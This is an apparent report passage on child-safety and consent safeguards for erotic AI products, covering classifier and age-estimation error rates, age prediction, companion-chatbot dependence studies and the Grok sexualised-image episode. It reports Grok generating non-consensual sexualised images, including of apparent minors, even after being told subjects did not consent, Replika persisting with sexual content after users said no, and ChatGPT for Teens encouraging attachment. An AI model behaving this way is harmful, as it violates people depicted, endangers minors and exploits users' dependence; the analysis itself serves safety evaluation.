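Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settle their disagreements by discussion. They then ran three classifiers on the images. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion matched the human labels 59.0% of the time, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and a service called Moderation API, apparently OpenAI's, 89.2%. The labels covered violence, hate and other categories as well as sex, so these figures don't measure accuracy on sexual images alone.

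People don't fully agree about such images either. Before discussion, the two annotators' agreement was 0.786, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A filter can't be much more reliable than the labels used to train and test it.

The researchers also placed a separate detector after each generator to see what got past it. On one set of requests, the share of unsafe images from the Bagel model fell from 47% to 27%. Some of the remaining unsafe images may have been violent or hateful rather than sexual, and the Moderation API, which labeled images as safe or unsafe, makes mistakes. But a company can't assume that adding an off-the-shelf detector will solve the problem.

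Filters seem to work better when they check the request and the image together. In *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, Muneer and Woo (2025) trained a model on a million request-image pairs. In their own test, it caught 93% of unsafe items, compared with 52% for existing safety filters, and about 15% of its flags were wrong. The approach makes sense for an adult mode because a request that mentions a school can help determine the age of someone whose face is ambiguous. But the test again covered all kinds of unsafe content, and the training data was only in English.

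None of these classifiers was designed to pick out minors among sexual images. According to OpenAI's documentation, its moderation service scores sexual content in both text and images, but scores sexual content involving minors only in text. A developer who relies on that service alone would get a warning about a sexual story involving a 15-year-old, but for a picture of the same scene would learn only that it was sexual, which isn't a reason to block it in an adult mode. OpenAI has other image checks for its own products, including a classifier for new abuse images, but the moderation service available to outside developers may not include them.

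Detection errors add up across the frames of a video. A six-second clip at 24 frames per second has 144 frames. If a detector wrongly flagged one innocent frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one frame in about 13% of innocent clips. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but a developer still has to decide how many flagged frames should block a clip.

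### Estimating age from a face

The best measurements of age estimation come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms on millions of photographs of real people. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which NIST updates regularly. By August 2025 they covered 33 algorithms, whose average errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices.

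With errors of that size, a threshold of exactly 18 would let many 17-year-olds through. Alcohol sellers handle a similar problem by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. NIST tests the algorithms on this policy by measuring how often they judge younger people to be 25 or older. These are its results for four of the 33 algorithms, from the best to the worst at age 17.

| Algorithm | Aged 14 | Aged 17 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
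|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| ROC 000 | 2.0% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 29.5% |
| Hzailu 001 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The median for 17-year-olds across all 33 was about 8%. The best performers may have improved little since then. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest rate at the same threshold in May 2026 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, though that figure may not cover exactly the same group.

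Idemia's algorithm had a low error rate of 1.9%, but it also judged about 90% of 20-year-olds to be under 25. An image product that used it with a threshold of 25 would refuse most pictures of people who look 20. This would block a good deal of lawful content, but it would be a sensible tradeoff for keeping out 17-year-olds, and a company might well accept it.

A shop that mistakes a 20-year-old for a 17-year-old can also correct the error by checking her driving licence. A generated woman has no date of birth, so there is no true age to check the estimate against. In the United States and England, the law on realistic images depends on the impression the picture gives. An estimator trained to guess the real ages of real people may predict that impression reasonably well, but NIST's error rates don't measure how well.

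The errors also varied by sex and region of birth. Most of the algorithms judged girls to be 25 or older more often than they did boys. Yoti's latest algorithm made this error with 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys the same age. One algorithm from the company Innovatrics placed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa at 25 or over, compared with 2% of those born in Eastern Europe. The figures for such small groups are uncertain by several percentage points, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain.

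This is a particular problem for an adult mode because generated sexual images often show women. When Leng and colleagues made sexual requests that didn't specify anyone's sex, three of the four models that could produce explicit images drew mostly women, in one case 80% of the time. The fourth drew mostly men. A product's average error rate could therefore be higher than NIST's average for both sexes, even if the algorithm performed as it did in the test.

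Age-estimation software would probably be less accurate on sexual pictures than on the immigration photographs, in which people faced the camera in good light. The average error of Yoti's latest algorithm for people aged 18 to 24 rose from 3.3 years on those photographs to 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at border crossings, where people often turned their heads. In a sexual picture, the face may be in profile, half hidden or out of frame. NIST did not test generated faces or bodies.

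### What the error rates mean for three million images

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that users made about 3.0 million sexualised images with Grok over 11 days around the start of 2026, and that 23,338 of them, or about 0.8%, appeared to show children.

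A company could have run a child detector on all of those images. The most accurate detector that Creţu and colleagues tested on their collection of web images of people flagged 92.4% of the pictures with children in them (its true positive rate) and mistakenly flagged 13.3% of the pictures without children (its false positive rate).

At those rates, the detector would have caught about 21,560 of the images that appeared to show children and missed about 1,770. It would also have flagged 13.3% of the other 2.98 million images, or about 396,000 images without a child. Only about 5% of its roughly 417,000 flags would have been correct.

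If *p* is the share of images that show children, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In Creţu's test, about 12% of the images showed children, and nearly half of the detector's flags were correct. In the Grok example, *p* is about 0.8%, so a much smaller share of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 13.3% to about 0.7%.

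This example illustrates scale and isn't a prediction about Grok or any other product. The rates come from ordinary web images, most of which showed nothing sexual. The detector also used the images' captions, whereas a generated image comes with a user's request, which may be misleading. A responsible company also wouldn't permit all of the 396,000 images, since many of the images people made with Grok showed real adults who hadn't consented.

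The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only refuses to show the picture, a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds and causes some irritation, so a company could reasonably accept a 13% false alarm rate. If a person reviews each flag, 417,000 flags at ten seconds each would take about 1,160 hours. If the company suspended accounts or reported users to the authorities based on the detector alone, it would falsely accuse many people.

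Blocking alone doesn't stop the user from trying again. If the detector misses 7.6% of pictures of children and its misses are independent, a user who generates nine such pictures has a roughly even chance of getting at least one through. Suspending users after repeated flags therefore adds protection that a better threshold can't, as long as reviewers check the flags first.

### Where text is harder to filter

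An image filter checks a finished picture, but a story can develop over months of messages. One message may give a character's age and another may describe sex without mentioning age, so a filter that checks each message separately will miss that the conversation as a whole is a sexual story about a child. Filtering the whole conversation costs more to run and can still miss a detail from early in the story.

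A character's stated age is easy to find in text, but users can easily falsify it. A user can say that a character is 22 and then give her a school uniform, a bedtime and the speech of an eight-year-old. A filter that relies on the stated age allows the story, while one that ignores it may block a story about an adult who looks or behaves young. A court might not accept the stated age either, as the Australian novelist's case shows.

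People can disagree about whether a piece of writing is sexual content involving a minor, and there isn't always a right answer. A novel may describe abuse in order to condemn it, a survivor may ask for help with a memoir, or two lovers in their thirties may talk about how they met at school. A developer who trains a filter on people's judgements will also train it on their disagreements.

Chatbot text is also harder to filter because it usually appears as it is written, whereas an image product can hold back a picture until the checks have finished. The user may already have read two paragraphs when the output filter stops the third. A company can delay the text until the filter has processed it, but then the user has to wait for every reply.

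Anyone can measure how well a text filter works. In 2022 OpenAI published 1,680 labelled passages for testing moderation models, with a separate label for sexual content involving minors. Researchers couldn't lawfully publish a similar set of pictures. But comparisons of text filters often report one overall score, which is a poor measure of performance on the rarest and most serious category. The filters in Yang's test were also judging short requests for pictures, so their poor results don't show how often filters misjudge chatbot erotica.

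On balance, a story that a filter misses is more likely than a missed image to be a borderline case that careful readers would disagree about. An image filter can miss a picture that any viewer would immediately recognise as a sexual image of a child, because it estimated the age a few years too high. Long role-play is the main exception for text, since a chatbot can drift over hundreds of messages into content nobody would defend.

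### Testing without breaking the law

Ideally, a developer would measure how often a product lets CSAM through by trying to generate it and counting the successes. With images, every success would be a crime in most countries. American law gives a defence to people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but the defence doesn't cover producing them and is far too narrow for a testing programme.

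To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 produces a forbidden picture, a tester has to make about 30,000 attempts without producing one. At the volume of the Grok example, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean about 300 forbidden pictures.

A developer can learn more about its filter than about its generator. Some child-protection organisations lawfully hold real abuse images and can run a company's classifier on them, as OpenAI's partners did with its new classifier. These tests measure how well the classifier recognises existing images, but not how often the generator produces abuse images or whether the classifier would recognise those.

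In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run supervised tests of whether models can produce CSAM. The plan also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed it but argued that testing should be compulsory. Developers would need authorisation before they start testing, and that authorisation wouldn't protect American staff who received the images.

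American proposals have been more limited. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who commented on the Anderegg ruling, has argued for a legal safe harbour for companies that test their models in good faith. In 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill that would encourage developers to screen their training data for CSAM and limit the liability of those who do. The bill would help developers clean their datasets, but screening existing pictures is different from testing a model by asking it to make new ones.

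OpenAI has supported a New York bill that would protect companies' efforts to prevent such material. A state law could reassure developers about state prosecutors, but it couldn't permit them to break federal law.

People who test text models have more freedom than those who test image generators, at least in the United States. In Canada and Australia, the text a chatbot produces in a successful test could count as child abuse material. Canada's defence for legitimate purposes might cover the work, but a company would want legal advice before running such tests in Canada.

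## Checking the user's age and the harms of erotic chat

Unlike a filter, an age gate checks the user rather than the output. If it works, it stops a 15-year-old from getting erotica or explicit pictures. It does very little to protect people depicted without their consent, because a man who uploads his former girlfriend's holiday photograph to make an explicit picture of her may be an adult who passes the check.

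An age check may also indirectly protect the person pictured, at least somewhat. Some school students make sexual images from photographs of classmates, and a working check would keep them out of the adult mode. An adult who has shown a passport may also hesitate to break the rules if he thinks the company could trace him.

A perfect age check would remove more of the risk from text models than from image generators. It would stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, and most of the remaining harm would fall on adults who chose to use the product. An image generator's age check would keep children from seeing the pictures, but verified adults could still make sexual images of other people, including children.

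### Three ways to check age

OpenAI starts with age prediction, which requires no action from the user. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when its user is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. These signals are indirect. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class do the same homework at the same hours, and a teacher preparing lessons may look like a pupil.

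In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) argues that age prediction matters more for ChatGPT than for the many other platforms that use it. Those platforms tend to have additional obstacles, such as credit card checks, so they use prediction as a backup, while ChatGPT relies on it as the first line of defence.

Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If the user submits a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie, which makes it harder for a minor to use an older brother's licence.

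A document check still can't show who uses the account afterwards. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its user has verified their age. This is good for privacy, but a teenager who borrows a verified parent's laptop gets the parent's access.

A selfie without a document gives only an estimate of age, with errors like those in the NIST tests. A 20-year-old the software rejects can still show her passport, though. OpenAI's help page gives no error rates for age prediction, selfies or documents.

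Each method takes away some privacy. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Even so, some adults won't want to show a passport to read erotica, since a leak could connect their names with their sexual interests. Age prediction lets them avoid showing a document, but OpenAI has to analyse the habits of hundreds of millions of adults to find the minors among them. If OpenAI learns only a user's age, the check also loses most of its deterrent effect on someone who wants to abuse an image generator.

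### What a 12% error rate implies

OpenAI's age prediction system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Engadget and The Decoder. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the system would have misclassified about 12 million.

That is an upper estimate of how many minors the erotic mode would have admitted through mistaken age predictions. Fewer would have used it, because many would never have asked for erotica. The estimate would also be lower if the 100 million included teenagers who gave their real age when they signed up, because OpenAI already applied the teen protections to them. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults". If that meant a document check for everyone, a mistaken prediction wouldn't have been enough to get in.

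Other omissions have the opposite effect. Teenagers have little reason to pose as adults for slightly franker answers about violence, but more reason to do so for erotica. OpenAI also updates its age predictions over time, so the share of minors it treats as adults at some point in a year could exceed the share in any one week.

The figure also doesn't distinguish between ages. A system that mostly mistook 17-year-olds for adults would be less worrying than one that made the same number of mistakes with 13-year-olds. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. No newer error rate is publicly known.

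There is also no published figure for adults wrongly treated as minors. A company can reduce the 12% of minors mistaken for adults by requiring stronger evidence that someone is an adult, but then more adults will fail the test. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If about 900 million of them were adults and 100 million were minors, each percentage point of adults misclassified would put nine million adults in the teen version. At a 5% error rate for adults and 12% for minors, the teen version would contain 45 million adults and 88 million minors, so about a third of its users would be there by mistake.

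OpenAI defaults to the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age. This is sensible because an adult can correct the mistake with a selfie, while a teenager who gets into an adult mode is unlikely to report it.

### Teen protections in late 2026

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17 that the company added to its Model Spec in December 2025. They cover romantic and sexualised role-play, among other things. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, settings and safeguards that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it classifies as belonging to teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings.

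In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published tests of the new version in *ChatGPT for Teens*. The report covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. The testers still rated it an "unacceptable risk" for minors, mainly because of how it handled mental health crises, alerts to parents and emotional attachment.

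The testers also checked whether age prediction would catch a teenager who had lied about being an adult. They registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, middle-school homework and summer camps, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked for verification.

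This test is too small to give an error rate comparable to the 12%. The system uses patterns over time, so a week may not have been long enough, and adults pretending to be 13 may not behave like real 13-year-olds. But these limits don't seem to fully excuse the result, because the testers had said they were 13. Any adult mode that relied on the same prediction would have been open to those accounts.

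KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR it had serious concerns about the methods, especially in the tests of parental alerts. Some of the testers' accounts had not been linked to a parent's account long enough to send alerts. That objection doesn't apply to the age test or the role-play refusals. The testing institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

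ChatGPT was good at refusing sexual role-play on accounts identified as belonging to teenagers, but in this test it failed to detect the teenagers who said they were adults. An adult mode would need both safeguards.

### How erotic chat can foster dependence

Unlike a sexual picture, a chatbot replies to its user. It can retain what he said last week, call him by the name he prefers, and adapt the next scene to whatever kept him talking. Over months, he may come to treat it as a partner. In this respect, text is probably riskier than images, even if nobody else ever sees the conversation.

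In January 2026, all eight members of OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing and AI opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to use it. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

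The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees also worried people might use the mode compulsively, drift towards more extreme content, and neglect their real relationships. These warnings are informed, but they are predictions, because OpenAI never released the mode.

An erotic chatbot can also press sexual content on people who don't want it. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed user reviews of Replika, a companion app. In 177 of about 800 reviews (22.1%), users complained that the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour that made them uncomfortable, sometimes after they told it "no" or "stop". In another 11.6%, users said the chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue it. People who write reviews aren't typical users, so the percentages don't measure how common either problem is. But a company that earns money from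 longer conversations has a reason to build a chatbot that makes them hard to end.

Other users want more sexual content than they get. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman and Andreou (2026) studied Character.AI, where people design and chat with characters, along with Reddit posts by its users. Many wanted intimate role-play with a young man who had power over them in the story. They complained about both too much sexual content and too little. A user who wants a slow romance and one who wants explicit scenes may choose the same character, so one general setting won't suit both.

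### What studies of companion chatbots measured

The clearest evidence about dependence is a fairly reassuring randomised trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This appears to be the same trial as in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned people to Replika or games for three weeks.

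Because the researchers assigned people at random, lonely people choosing companions can't explain the result. But they told participants to chat daily, and following instructions for three weeks is very different from talking to the same character every night for a year. An average can also hide severe dependence in a few people, and 183 participants are too few to learn much about rare harms such as suicide.

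Studies of people who chose to use companion chatbots are less reassuring. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites evidence that these chatbots can reduce loneliness and improve mood, but also a study linking intensive use and frequent self-disclosure to lower wellbeing, particularly among people with little support offline. The link could run in either direction, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

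*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) proposes that AI companions intensify whatever emotional state a person brings to them, which could explain the mixed results. It draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, and found positive, neutral and negative outcomes. If this explanation is right, the average effect on users matters less than whether a company can recognise those who are already struggling. Thirty interviews can suggest this pattern but can't show how common each outcome is.

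None of this evidence separates sexual content from companionship in general. The trial compared a companion with games, and the interviews concerned whole relationships. The study that comes closest, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), found 23 user posts describing compulsive sexual use. Its researchers didn't class this as a separate type of addiction, because they saw sex as one use of a chatbot rather than a distinct way of relating to it. They thought that being able to get exactly the content one wanted, which image generators also allow, encouraged compulsive use.

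To isolate the effect of sexual content, researchers would have to give two groups of adults the same companion chatbot, with sexual content for only one group, and follow both for months. Sexual content might well strengthen users' attachment to the chatbot, as sex often does between people. But most of the risk may come from the chatbot's memory, constant availability and affection, and if so, banning erotica while keeping the affectionate companion would remove little of it. Common Sense Media's testers found some of this companion-like behaviour in the teen version of ChatGPT, which told a user whose friends were worried, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

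### Cases involving minors

In the best-known case, Sewell Setzer III's mother alleged that the Character.AI chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into sexual conversations and an emotional relationship. The companies she sued settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death or how much the sexual content contributed.

Vaishnavi J reported in September 2025 that OpenAI, Replika and Character.AI all faced lawsuits alleging that their chatbots could promote self-harm or expose teenagers to sexualised interactions. According to The Indian Express, the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 alleged that it had made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that this reinforced delusions and encouraged dangerous behaviour. Their allegations concern a chatbot whose erotic mode OpenAI had shelved.

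Independent tests give some support to the worry about minors. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion products with experts from Stanford's medical school, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Many young people might be exposed. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, but that includes asking for emotional support and talking about mental health, so the figure isn't a count of romantic relationships.

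### Harm to users and harm to other people

An adult who opens an erotic chat has chosen to do so and can close it, but a woman whose colleague uses an image generator to make a nude image from her photograph didn't agree to it and can't stop it by leaving the product. That is a good reason to tolerate more risk to adult users than to third parties. People accept risks to themselves from alcohol and gambling, but most would object to losing their own money through a stranger's gambling.

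The argument is weaker when the user's choice is less free. A 14-year-old can't consent to sexual conversations. An adult who has become dependent on a chatbot may keep returning to it even though he wishes he could stop, and the Replika reviewers who said "no" hadn't chosen what followed. The harm can also be severe even when the user chose the chat freely. If erotic chat contributes to even a few suicides, those deaths are worse than many of the harms that pictures cause, and they devastate families who never used the product.

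A company's options for reducing the harm also differ. A chatbot company deals with the same user over time, so it can limit long sessions, notice signs of distress, and stop the chatbot from claiming to love the user. It could also offer self-contained erotic stories instead of a chatbot that plays a lover and remembers past conversations. This would give up some of what users want but avoid much of the attachment that OpenAI's advisers feared. OpenAI planned a conversational mode, which carried more of this risk than erotic text has to.

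The company has no such relationship with the woman in the photograph, and may not hear from her until the picture has reached her colleagues. For adults, the known risks of erotic chat therefore seem easier to manage than those of a generator that can make nude images of real people. This judgement could change, because the evidence on long-term dependence is limited.

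## How Grok's explicit mode turned out

xAI released the kind of product that OpenAI held back, so Grok is the best available case for judging an explicit image mode by its results. The evidence is messy, though, because most of the pictures that researchers counted came from public photo editing on X.

### The first complaints and the January restrictions

Complaints about Spicy began within days of its release in August 2025. A reporter for The Verge applied the preset to a picture of Taylor Swift and got a topless video without asking for nudity. The same month, 16 advocacy groups asked US regulators to investigate the mode. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California later alleged that the preset almost always showed a woman naked from the waist up, whether or not the user had asked for that (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*).

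The larger wave came from Grok's public account on X. Throughout December, more and more users asked the account to undress people in photographs, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms. On December 28 the account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two young girls, but the text was generated by a chatbot and wasn't a statement from xAI. The next day X introduced a feature for altering photographs, The Independent reported in *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

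On December 31 Musk shared an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

Some of the pictures showed minors in very little clothing, which appeared to violate xAI's acceptable use policy. By January 2 the French government had called some of the sexual content "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026).

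X first restricted the account on January 9 (January 8, according to the *Times*), when it limited image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had made only 22% of the images until then, so the change shut out the people who had made the other 78%, but anyone willing to pay could still use the same tool.

X announced a second set of restrictions on January 14. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. For the rest of Grok, X promised only to block pictures of real people in such clothing where they were illegal. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted that X didn't immediately specify where that was.

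The restrictions had a clear effect on the public account. In late December, about half of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. The paywall can explain why there were fewer images, but paying users had no obvious reason to want a much smaller share of bikini pictures, so X had probably tightened its filters before announcing the change.

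### What researchers counted

The estimate of 3.0 million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4,621,335 image posts that Grok's account made over 11 days. With the help of an AI tool, the group classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712, and 101 of them appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts.

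A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. For a rare kind of image, the standard error of the count is roughly its square root, or about 10 for a count of 101. The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or 81 to 121 images in the sample. Multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 sexualised images of children. For all sexualised images, the range is only about 1% either way, so errors in that figure would come almost entirely from the definition and the AI tool.

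The range of 19,000 to 28,000 doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. If the researchers mistook 50 young-looking adults for children, out of nearly 13,000 sexualised images, the true figure would be about half their estimate. If they mistook 50 teenagers for adults, it would be about 50% higher than their estimate.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another, apparently OpenAI's moderation service, to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. For *Grok Unleashed*, the first report from AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to describe the people in each picture and checked 100 images by hand. The three studies compare as follows.

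| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Images analysed | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | 20,000, from 8,500 users |
| What they counted | Sexualised men, women and children | Sexualised women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
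| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |
| Apparent minors | 101 sexualised images (0.5%) | Not counted separately | 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire (0.15%) |

The gap between 65% and 41% comes mostly from what the researchers included. According to The Independent, almost two million of the three million sexualised images in CCDH's count showed women. A separate team using different tools produced the similar *Times* figure of at least 1.8 million, which covers two fewer days.

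The counts of minors agree less well. Bouchaud's model classified 2% of images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Most of these weren't sexualised, and a manual check found the 30 sexualised images in the table, some of very young children. CCDH's share of such images is more than three times as high. The studies covered different dates and counted different kinds of picture, and at least some of the gap may come from the difficulty of judging whether a teenager is 17 or 19.

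Smaller counts vary even more. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that the detection company Copyleaks estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image per minute in the stream it watched on December 31. CCDH's total works out to 190 sexualised images per minute, but Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual and called its estimate conservative. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reported that an independent researcher, Genevieve Oh, put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%.

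All the large counts rely on software. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that assesses suspected abuse images, reported that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The charity's analysts look at the pictures and know the legal standard, so their report is much better evidence that such images exist than a classifier's estimate, though it can't show how many there are.

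### Consent and legality

CCDH's count of sexualised images covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, with sexual fluids, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An image could therefore count without being nude or illegal, as Musk's picture of himself in a bikini presumably would have.

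CCDH also didn't examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits of real photographs, how many started from a picture that was already sexual, or how many showed people who had consented.

Bouchaud's data on requests suggest that many of the people depicted hadn't consented. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. People therefore mostly used Grok on what somebody else had posted. These figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, so they don't give a rate of non-consensual images.

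Only 6% of the images Bouchaud collected showed public figures that the model could identify. In most cases involving minors, a teenager had posted her own picture with a harmless request, and other users then asked for sexualised versions in the replies. Grok produced them in every instance the report describes.

*Grok'd*, by the British nonprofit Centre for Information Resilience, analysed 1,625 abusive image requests and also found that women were the main targets. Of these requests, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. Because the researchers selected requests that were abusive, the figures can't show how common the abuse was.

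CCDH estimated that Grok generated about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children, including children in bikinis. Some commentators claim more than the counts support. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that figure is the middle of CCDH's range, not the minimum. A picture of a child in a bikini also may not meet the American definition of such material, which requires sexually explicit conduct, even if it plainly violates the child.

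The counts also cover only what Grok's account posted on X, so they exclude anything people made in the app or on the website. X was slow to remove some of the worst pictures. On January 15, about 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample (29%) were still accessible. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it.

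### The app and the website after January

The *Times* found that the Grok account had largely stopped putting women in bikinis after the second set of restrictions, though it still put them in some other revealing outfits. The app and the website continued to generate sexual content in private.

AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. They included deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who may have been minors, which the group reported to French regulators and to a French organisation that handles reports of abuse material. The proportion probably doesn't hold for all of Grok's users, because people who make innocuous images may be less likely to show up in such a collection. But these pictures were far more explicit than most of those on X.

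A Verge reporter then tested whether the new restrictions protected men by uploading photographs of himself and asking for versions with less clothing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* says that Grok made them for free in the app, on the website and through its chat window on X, and that the website didn't require an account. The rule X announced applied to everybody, though a filter that protects women better than men may have been the quickest response to complaints mostly about women.

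In the most careful test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues, according to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026). They asked Grok for sexualised versions and in some cases told it that the person hadn't consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3, reports that Grok still sometimes produced them.

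Reuters made similar requests of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused, according to dev.ua. Grok's pictures in this test stopped short of full nudity. The refusals show that a company can build a product that rejects such requests, but not that one with an adult mode would reject them as reliably, since ChatGPT, at least, doesn't offer explicit pictures to anyone.

In April, after an NBC report, X said it prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from undressing real people with its tools. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, still on Grok's website, and that the deepfakes disappeared shortly afterwards.

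### What the company says

xAI and X have consistently blamed users. In January an X spokesperson said that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, TechSpot reported. Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He also described unexpected results as the work of people hacking the prompts, and said the company fixed such bugs immediately. His denial is narrower than it sounds, since most of the pictures of children that researchers described showed them in bikinis or similar clothing.

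The company gave its fullest account in November 2026, after the Virginia and Oregon suits. According to Gantert, it said people who tried to make sexual images of minors or of unwilling adults had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. It said automated checks now review every request before Grok Imagine generates anything, and every picture afterwards. It also takes action against accounts and reports users to the police when warranted. The company has sued at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of making CSAM with Grok.

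AI Forensics found that plain requests worked in December and early January, so people didn't need to get round the filters. The Reuters reporters later got results even while openly saying that the subject didn't consent. Some users surely did try to defeat the filters, and no filter catches everything. But checking every request and every picture doesn't help much if the checks permit what the company's terms forbid.

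### Investigations and their results so far

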